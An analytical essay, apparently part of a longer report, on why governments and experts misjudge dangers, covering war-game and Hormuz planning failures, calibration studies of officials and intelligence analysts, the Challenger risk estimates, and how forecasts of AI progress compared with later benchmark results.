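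Blue sent an ultimatum demanding surrender, and Van Riper decided to strike first. Red fired cruise missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives attacked the fleet. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences, and Blue lost sixteen warships, including an aircraft carrier, within minutes. In a real battle, some 20,000 Americans would have died.

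The organisers then declared the ships afloat again and continued the exercise. That was defensible, because it was a large exercise with other things to test, but the new restrictions on Red are harder to defend. The organisers ordered Van Riper to switch on his anti-aircraft radar so that Blue could target it, forbade his troops to shoot down approaching aircraft, and required him to reveal his units' positions on request. He stepped down and wrote a 21-page classified critique in which he called the result "preordained", but he received no reply. The official report attributed his tactics to a renegade element in the enemy leadership.

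The game showed that a weaker enemy with cheap weapons could do great damage to a modern fleet in those waters. It did not test whether Iran could close the strait to oil tankers, so it did not forecast what happened in 2026. The game is also an example of how an organisation can pay for a test and then set aside an unwelcome result, much as British officers did with reports from Manchuria.

### How planning treated the closure

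Two weeks into the war, CNN's *Trump Administration Underestimated Iran War’s Impact* (2026) cited several unnamed sources who said that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had significantly underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. Three sources said that senior officials had admitted to members of Congress in classified briefings that they had not planned for a closure in response to the strikes. Other current and former officials told CNN that any American plan for military action against Iran would take a closure into account. Both accounts can be true if the armed forces had a standing plan and the people preparing this operation gave it little weight.

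According to CNN's sources, a small circle made the decision. Officials from the Treasury and the Department of Energy attended some of the planning meetings, but their departments' forecasts, which earlier administrations would have treated as essential, were secondary. World supplies of oil and gas were plentiful, American production was at a record high, and officials did not consider the economic risk a major factor.

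One explanation in the reports is that some officials thought closing the strait would hurt Iran more than the United States. Rubio had called it "economic suicide" in June 2025. These officials reasoned that Iran would hold back because it would have to use mines, which would stop its own exports, but Iran turned out not to need mines.

Past experience seemed to support the officials. In late 2011 President Barack Obama secretly warned Iran not to interfere with the strait, and Iran backed down. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and Iran again left the strait open. But the United States was not trying to overthrow the Iranian government in either case. In 2026 the first attacks killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump called for the government's fall. A regime fighting for survival had much less reason for restraint, so the earlier cases were a poor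 reference class.

Trump may also have expected Iran's government to collapse before it could act. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had assured him that it could be toppled, and American commandos had captured the president of Venezuela in January. Officials apparently also believed that allies would help reopen the strait if necessary.

These assumptions compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official gives the Iranian government a 50% chance of surviving the first days, a 40% chance of closing the strait if it survives, and a 30% chance of keeping it closed for months if it does close it. The chance of a long closure is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. Someone who puts the three figures at 90%, 90% and 80% gets about 65%. None of the first official's estimates looks reckless alone, but together they make a long closure seem unlikely enough to set aside.

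The White House disputes that it was unprepared. In March a spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said detailed planning had prepared the whole administration for anything Iran might do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said naval escorts for tankers had always been part of the plan. Another spokeswoman, Olivia Wales, later told The New York Times that Trump had known Iran would try to stop shipping, and that American forces had destroyed many mines and more than forty mine-laying vessels.

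The destroyed vessels are good evidence that the government expected Iran to attempt a closure. They also fit the newspaper's finding that Pentagon planners focused on mines. At a Senate hearing in June 2025, Admiral Brad Cooper, who later commanded American forces in the region, discussed mines but not drones, and indicated the military could deal with a closure in "weeks and months". In March 2026 the Navy was refusing shipping companies' requests for escorts, which the Pentagon considered too dangerous. The government has not published its plans, but the public evidence suggests that it prepared for a mined strait and gave too little weight to a long closure by other means.

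### The war since February

Trump had said the war would be over within six weeks. On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that allowed sixty days for negotiations, but it soon broke down. The Week's *Strait of Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported on 10 July that Iran had attacked ships using a route near the coast of Oman, and that the United States had struck more than 170 military targets in response. The next day, Trump said talks would continue but declared the ceasefire over (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026).

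By late August an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members had died in combat-related operations. Tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was down 90%, according to Hilotin, in *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint*. Attackers hit at least twelve tankers in one week of October, according to The National's *Strait of Hormuz attacks surge as Iran steps up campaign* (2026). On 21 November, ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) reported that there were more attacks in October and November than in any earlier months of the war.

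By then, the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, had confirmed 130 incidents in the region, most of them attacks, and the deaths of at least 25 seafarers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran keeps firing on tankers for transiting Hormuz despite hopes of peace*. Attacks continued in early December. The DeepDraft's *Strait of Hormuz LNG Tanker Attack Leaves Fire Uncontained* (2026) reported that one had left a gas tanker on fire. Another tanker had been hit a few hours earlier.

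### A failed forecast and an unheeded one

A forecast can be wrong, or it can be sound but have little effect on the decision, and the two problems need different remedies. Better knowledge of the Ukrainian army would have improved the 2022 forecasts of Kyiv's fall, most of which were wrong. Another study of Hormuz would probably have made little difference in 2026, because the officials who made the decision already had the warning. The warning might have mattered more if energy and treasury officials had had a larger part in the planning, or if someone had been responsible for working out how to keep oil moving during a long closure.

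The two kinds of error can occur in the same war. Western governments had useful knowledge about Ukraine from the trainers' reports and the specialists' warnings but made little use of it. In the Iranian case, Gabbard's warning competed with a more hopeful forecast from Netanyahu and senior aides, which some leaders preferred and which failed. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) found in July that none of the main expectations behind the war had come true: the regime had not collapsed or given in, and it could still launch missiles and drones across the region.

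A leader can also believe a warning and go ahead anyway, as Moltke did in 1914. Trump may have judged that stopping Iran's nuclear programme was worth a closure of the strait. If so, one would expect his government to have prepared extensively for a long closure, and there is little public evidence that it did. But without the planning documents, nobody outside the government can say how far it disbelieved the warning and how far it accepted the risk.

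Whether the American government underestimated the danger of a closure of Hormuz therefore depends on whose estimates we count. Gabbard and the war-game participants judged the danger well, but the officials CNN described underestimated it. A historian who looks only at the final decision will conclude that the government underestimated the danger, even though parts of it had been describing that danger for years.

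The analysts who overrated Russia and the officials who discounted the risk that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz both had recent experience of the country they were judging, but under conditions that no longer applied. The analysts were reasoning from Russia's successes in Crimea and Syria, and the officials could point to 2011 and 2025, when Iran had left the strait open. Inexperience therefore does not explain either error well.

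## What studies show about inexperience, doctrine and incentives

Researchers have studied overconfidence and learning about rare events without relying on famous failures. They have collected many judgments regardless of outcome, and run experiments in which they control what people have seen. The evidence on doctrine and incentives still consists mostly of individual cases.

### A survey of nearly 2,000 officials

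For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty countries between 2015 and 2023. The officials were studying at four colleges, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. About three-quarters were military officers, and the rest came from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most year groups more than 90% took part, so the sample was not limited to people who liked forecasting.

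Each official read 30 to 40 statements, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. The officials made 63,130 judgments in total. Statements they thought 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time, and those they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

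The statements the officials rated as more likely were more often true, but the officials' overconfidence roughly cancelled out this knowledge. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.250 they would have earned by answering 50% to everything. About 96% would have scored better by being less certain of every answer.

Career incentives probably don't explain these errors, because nobody's budget or promotion depended on the surveys. Military doctrine probably doesn't explain them either, because 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys were about as overconfident. A lack of feedback is more plausible, since every group told Friedman that they had never received this kind of information about their own judgments.

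Friedman could survey each official only once, so repeated practice was not possible. Instead, 689 randomly selected officials first read a short text, which took two minutes on average. It explained that earlier groups had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. These officials averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 who had not read it (lower is better). About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. The effect is impressive for two minutes' reading, but those who read the text still did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, and nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

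The survey measured quick, individual intuitions, whereas a ministry's estimate may go through weeks of drafting and review. Most of the statements also concerned current facts, but about 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts, though this may be because the questions were harder.

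### Which way the errors run

Overconfidence can make a danger look smaller or larger, depending on what a person is confident about. An official who is 90% sure that an invasion will succeed is probably underestimating the danger to the invader. If the official is instead 90% sure that a hostile country is hiding weapons, they are probably overestimating a threat. Friedman thinks overconfidence contributes to both mistakes, and he argues that leaders are likely to underestimate the risks of their own policies. His argument makes sense when leaders are judging whether a plan will work, but it doesn't imply that they underestimate dangers from other sources.

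Another of his experiments found a bias towards believing whatever statement a question contained. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, while others estimated the chance that Islamic State had killed more. The two average answers should have added up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% in 244 of them. People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to agree with what they read.

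Because of this bias, the wording of a question can change how large a danger seems. Suppose an official should put the chance of a disaster at 20%, and the ten-point excess is split equally between the two ways of asking. The official would answer 25% if asked for the chance of the disaster, but 85% if asked for the chance of avoiding it, which implies only a 15% chance of disaster.

In the survey, 32% of the statements that respondents gave a 10% chance of being true were true. This is the survey result that best supports the argument about catastrophes. An agency that made the same error about disasters would underestimate them threefold. But the result depends on the share of all the survey's statements that were true, which appears from the figures to have been about half. With a share that high, a person who knows little and answers 10% will usually be too low.

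Most conceivable disasters never happen, so the same ignorance can produce estimates that are too high. If officials gave each of 1,000 conceivable disasters a 2% chance and five happened, they would have expected 20, four times as many as occurred. Friedman advises people to treat an outcome they think unlikely as having a chance closer to 40% than to 10%. That advice is good for questions like those in the survey but would be absurd for estimating the chance of a nuclear war next year.

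### Forecasts made inside intelligence agencies

Working analysts have done much better than the officials in the survey. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that fifteen Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts recorded a numerical probability for each forecast, but their readers in government saw only words such as "very unlikely". Experts from outside the analysts' division then checked the outcomes.

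About 94% of the forecasts pointed in the right direction, and the average Brier score was 0.074. The analysts were underconfident, meaning their probabilities should have been closer to 0% or 100%. Their average probability was within one percentage point of the share of events that occurred, so they showed almost no tendency to predict too many events or too few. The events included harmless ones, and some forecasts stated that something would not happen, so these results do not quite test for bias about danger. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a later study of the Canadian programme, again found high accuracy and underconfidence.

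Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. The analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Barnes also had an interest in the result, since he had directed the division whose work he was assessing, as Mandel explained in the Canadian magazine Policy Options.

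In *Judging political judgment*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2014) questioned the comparison with less successful forecasters. Tetlock's earlier research had found that political experts were overconfident, but many of their forecasts looked five years ahead or more. Of the Canadian forecasts, 96% covered less than a year. The Canadian analysts also got more than half of their questions almost perfectly right, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. But a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces would clash by a certain date looks easy afterwards if they did not, even if they came close.

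Average scores are also a poor measure of how well analysts forecast catastrophes. Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts should not expect praise if their only mistake was missing the Third World War. If the Canadian analysts had made one more forecast, assigning zero probability to a world war just before it began, their average Brier score would have worsened only from 0.074 to about 0.075.

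Two smaller American studies that Friedman cites had mixed results. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by intelligence analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments by American intelligence agencies about which countries would seek nuclear weapons. The agencies were very inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller concluded that they had learned from their early failures. This is some of the best evidence that experience can improve an institution's forecasts. The agencies have also tended to overestimate how far nuclear weapons would spread, partly because they focused on what countries could build.

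No single correction would suit all these forecasters. Friedman's officials needed to move their probabilities towards 50%, while the Canadian analysts needed to move theirs away from it. When Mandel and Barnes changed every 90% to 100% and every 10% to 0%, with smaller adjustments in between, the typical gap between probabilities and results fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They warned other agencies against copying this before studying their own records. The method is also dangerous because it would change a 10% chance of a catastrophe to zero.

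*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises agencies for warning analysts only about overconfidence. Analysts may respond by hedging everything, which makes their reports less useful and no better informed.

### How people learn about rare events

The clearest experimental evidence on inexperience comes from *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004). In the experiment, 100 students in Israel chose between pairs of options with different payoffs. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money. Each student faced three of six problems, so 25 students in each group faced each problem. The table shows three of the problems.

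| Gamble | Certain alternative | Gambled after reading the odds | Gambled after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Win 3 points | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Win 3 points | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 points | 36% | 72% |

In the last problem, a person can accept a small loss to avoid a rare large one, as a government does when it pays for flood defences. Most of the students who read the odds accepted the small loss, but most of those who learned by sampling took the risk, even though the gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points.

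Small samples explain much of the difference. The typical student pressed the buttons fifteen times, or about seven times per button. An outcome that occurs 10% of the time has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven tries. Across the six problems, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the problem with the large loss, twelve students saw that loss too rarely, and all twelve took the gamble. Six of the other thirteen students took it.

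Students also gave more weight to what they had seen recently. The payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, while those in the first half predicted 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last things a person saw, so this habit reduces its influence even when the sample is large.

Researchers disagree about how much of the tendency to underweight rare events is psychological. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that people see too few rare events, so their choices are reasonable given their samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even after accounting for this sampling error. If sampling error is the main cause, an institution could correct much of the problem by consulting longer records. But if people also underweight the events they have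 seen, its staff might know the true frequency and still act as if it were lower.

Small samples make most people's estimates of a rare risk too low, but they do not lower the average estimate. Consider a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year. About 74% of officials with thirty-year careers would never see one, and might conclude that the danger was negligible. The other 26% would see at least one, which suggests a rate more than three times the true one. The average observed rate across all the officials would still be 1%. At any given time, though, an institution is likely to be run by people who have seen no such disaster, and it may overreact after one happens.

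Reading about a rare event can have the opposite effect. In experiments where people know the odds, they tend to choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents who read this figure may worry more than doctors who know the same figure but have vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. The parents may give the risk more weight when they decide, even if they accept that it is only one in 14,000.

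Nobody has experienced an unprecedented catastrophe, so people know of it only through descriptions, which could lead them to give it too much weight. British ministers in the 1930s, for example, read many descriptions of what bombing would do to London. But people do experience the years without a catastrophe. In experiments, people who knew the odds chose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20. At first they tended to take the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback they came to prefer the gamble. A government that takes a new danger seriously may likewise lose interest after several quiet years.

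Good evidence shows that people neglect rare losses when they learn from short, uneventful experience. The evidence that this makes institutions underestimate catastrophes is weaker, because the subjects were students who could lose 64 cents, and institutions can consult records and specialists. Regular feedback seems to help forecasters, but those forecasting unprecedented catastrophes can't get it. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* gives the example of weather forecasters, who find out quickly whether they were right and are particularly well calibrated.

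### The chance of losing a Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA to estimate the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

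The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two vehicles, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, or one in about 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and less than one in a million if the managers' figure was.

The 110 flights after Challenger included one loss, even though NASA had made the Shuttle safer. If the managers' figure were right, the chance of any loss in those flights would have been about one in 900. This comparison leaves out Challenger itself, which might seem unfair to count because its loss prompted the estimates. Two accidents are too few to establish the true rate precisely, but they rule out the managers' figure for practical purposes.

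The information for a better estimate was available before the accident. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's boosters. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that very careful selection and inspection might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and wrote that for a vehicle with a crew the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They preferred engineering judgment to failure statistics, but NASA's own engineers were far more pessimistic than they were.

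Managers also learned the wrong lesson from successful flights. The rubber seals in the boosters were not designed to erode, but hot gas had eroded them on earlier missions. In a test, the seals failed only when the damage was three times as deep, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that any erosion was a sign of a problem. If each flight had a 1% risk of failure, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 flights before the Challenger disaster would succeed, so their success was very weak evidence that the risk was below 1%.

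Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure and did not choose between them. The managers might have wanted to assure the government that NASA was reliable, to keep its funding, or they might have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The flight schedule added to the pressure. NASA originally certified engines for at most half the time that sample engines had run without failure. It later allowed one set of turbine blades to run for up to 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks after exactly that long.

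Money and deadlines cannot explain everything, because NASA's software staff kept much higher standards at the same agency. A separate team looked for faults in every program before a flight and treated any error as very serious, even though nobody had been in danger. Feynman praised this system highly but reported that managers had begun suggesting cuts to the tests. The contrast suggests that established working practices can protect an organisation from pressure to be optimistic, at least for a time.

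Engineers' estimates can be unreliable too. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of failure for the shuttle's main engines alone at 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put it at 1 in 10,000. Rocketdyne had a commercial reason to be optimistic, but its engineers may also have believed they had fixed most of the faults.

### Optimism about new weapons

In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Herbert Lin argues that the American armed forces repeatedly expect too much of new technology in the short term. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a gun that would fire projectiles by electromagnetic force, and cancelled it in 2021 because its barrel wore out too fast and it needed too much power. The Army spent at least $19 billion on the Future Combat System, a network of vehicles, drones and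 sensors, before cancelling it. The Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, meant to shield the whole country from Soviet missiles, cost tens of billions of dollars and produced no deployed weapon.

Lin's explanation is partly cultural. The American military admires people who complete a mission despite obstacles, and this "can-do" attitude makes a warning about engineering problems sound like defeatism. A study of the Future Combat System by the research organisation RAND found that managers felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated. The head of the Strategic Defense Initiative claimed that the country could achieve almost any technical goal it chose to pursue. Lin also cites a 2024 study by Heidi Demarest, Tyler Jost and Robert Schub, which attributed officials' optimism about coercing other countries with cyberattacks to military culture rather than expertise.

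Incentives also encourage optimistic forecasts. The manager of a weapons programme competes with other programmes for money, and one who reports problems candidly may lose the budget before the weapon has a chance to work. Some managers deliberately mislead, which researchers call strategic misrepresentation. Others believe their own optimistic forecasts, because people demand less evidence for welcome news than for unwelcome news. An outsider who sees only the public forecast cannot tell whether the manager believes it.

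Lin makes a plausible case, but he chose his examples to illustrate it, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Some technologies exceeded expectations. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system now called GPS because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. The American military now worries that it depends on GPS too much. Lin accepts that people also underestimate what technology will do in the long run.

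Overestimating a weapon's usefulness can lead to underestimating a danger, although the two errors are different. In the early 1970s the United States began to deploy missiles that each carried several warheads for separate targets. American officials expected to keep this advantage for a generation, and their optimism prevented them from seeing the danger the weapon would create for the United States. The Soviet Union soon developed its own version and put more warheads on its larger missiles. Each country could then threaten to destroy the other's land-based missiles with only part of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis.

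### Doctrine and incentives compared

The evidence that doctrine affects what institutions notice is moderately strong. The best evidence comes from cases where someone already had the missing knowledge, such as the rocket failure statistics or what officials knew about nuclear fires. Statistical evidence is much scarcer. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, scored 105 assessments that Dutch military analysts wrote during training. Assessments that followed the accepted standards of intelligence work more closely were more often right, but following the standards was only weakly related to how precise the probabilities were. The study did not randomly assign analysts to methods, so better analysts may simply have followed the standards more closely.

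There is also moderately strong evidence that incentives affect what officials say in public. Evidence that incentives change private beliefs is weak, because researchers seldom have both a private and a public estimate from the same person. Feynman came close, but the two estimates he compared came from different people, so the managers may have believed what they said.

Incentives can also lead intelligence agencies to overstate threats. Tetlock and Mellers point out that people usually blame an analyst more for missing a major event than for predicting one that never happens. After a well-known mistake, an agency's easiest response is to avoid repeating it, which can lead to the opposite mistake. American agencies missed the attacks of September 2001 and a year later overestimated Iraq's weapons. This sequence fits the theory but does not prove that the first failure caused the second.

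A programme manager, by contrast, loses money by admitting that a weapon has faults, and rarely suffers for a disaster that happens years later. A defence ministry may therefore exaggerate an enemy's missiles while playing down the dangers of its own.

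## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of disasters, because developers publish new test results every few months. Most of the numerical forecasts that people made between 2022 and early 2026 were too low. But leading researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected far too much of AI, and company leaders have recently predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred.

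### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people selected for their top records in forecasting contests, usually on short-range political questions. The others were experts in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons who had no proven record as forecasters.

The participants worked from June to October in four stages and revised their forecasts after discussing them in teams. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that prizes went to people whose written arguments improved others' forecasts. The organisers could not wait for the answers to questions about the years after 2030, so for those questions they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

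By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, some of which concerned AI. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three of these results were scores on benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI models.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
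| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on the rapid improvement of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

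The participants underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts overestimated progress by more on both questions. Their better record on AI may therefore reflect specialists' optimism about their own fields as well as their knowledge.

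Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Typical individuals in either group did no better than a simple rule that projected the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of the risk of a catastrophe.

### The LEAP panel

Since June 2025 the institute has surveyed a new group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who come from universities, companies and policy organisations and were chosen as the kind of people governments consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

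*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, had already argued that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and so had a reason to welcome evidence of fast progress. But the article also lists forecasts that Todd got wrong, and the institute's reports support several of its comparisons.

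FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, each of which might take a doctoral student several days. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, called its time horizon. A model with a three-hour time horizon succeeds on 80% of tasks that would take an expert three hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

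| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
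| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five of fifteen problems. Earlier models had together solved three of the fifteen, though none had solved more than one. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025. On either figure, AI took only weeks to reach the level experts had forecast for 2030.

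The panel's forecast of time horizons went out of date even faster. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and used a starting time horizon of 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. One panellist had interpreted METR's data as showing fourfold to tenfold annual growth. Even at the lower rate, the horizon would rise from 3.1 hours to eight in about eight months.

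One of LEAP's best-known figures does not belong in this comparison because it is not a probability and can't be scored as one. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose that description in 2030. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", would have answered 25%.

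### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest recent error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences took part in a survey. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute had chosen the seven Millennium problems in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published its AI's solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

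LEAP's experts came closer in 2025, on an easier question that also counted solutions reached with substantial help from AI. Their median forecasts for such a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

One result can't prove a 10% forecast wrong. Many panellists who gave low figures justified them by pointing out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. If solutions came at random at that rate, the chance of another one, by anybody, would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' figures for 2027 and 2030 are almost identical to these, as if they expected AI to make little difference before 2030. But individual panellists disagreed widely, and a quarter gave at least an even chance by 2030.

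Some forecasts were low because the prize rules require at least two years between publication of a solution and an award. Many panellists thought this made an award by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI achieved in mathematics.

Others distrusted the companies. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem and would have the result within a year or a year and a half. Panellists with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed this, and one wrote of "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". A rival company produced the solution twenty months after Hassabis spoke. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel about other tests, had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

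### Predictions that ran ahead of events

AI's founders, who were among the leading experts on computers, made the opposite mistake and overestimated how fast AI would progress. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation.

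Prominent people still make predictions that fail. By September 2026, the website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five predictions and judged four wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had said AI would make radiologists obsolete. Elon Musk had said it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The sample is tiny, and it is unrepresentative because the website deliberately picks the loudest predictions.

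Marking predictions right or wrong also hides how late the predicted events came. Todd finds that company leaders were the main group that overestimated progress, but only slightly. Anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. A year of the scenario's progress would take about eighteen months at 65% and about sixteen at 75%.

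Those averages combine hits and misses. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether the comparison uses the curve the authors intended or the one they published, which contained an error. The authors graded their own scenario, but they reported results suggesting it was too fast.

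If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, this would happen between August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates, because computing power and research staff would grow more slowly. The most important part of the scenario is therefore still untested, and a good score for 2025 provides little evidence about it.

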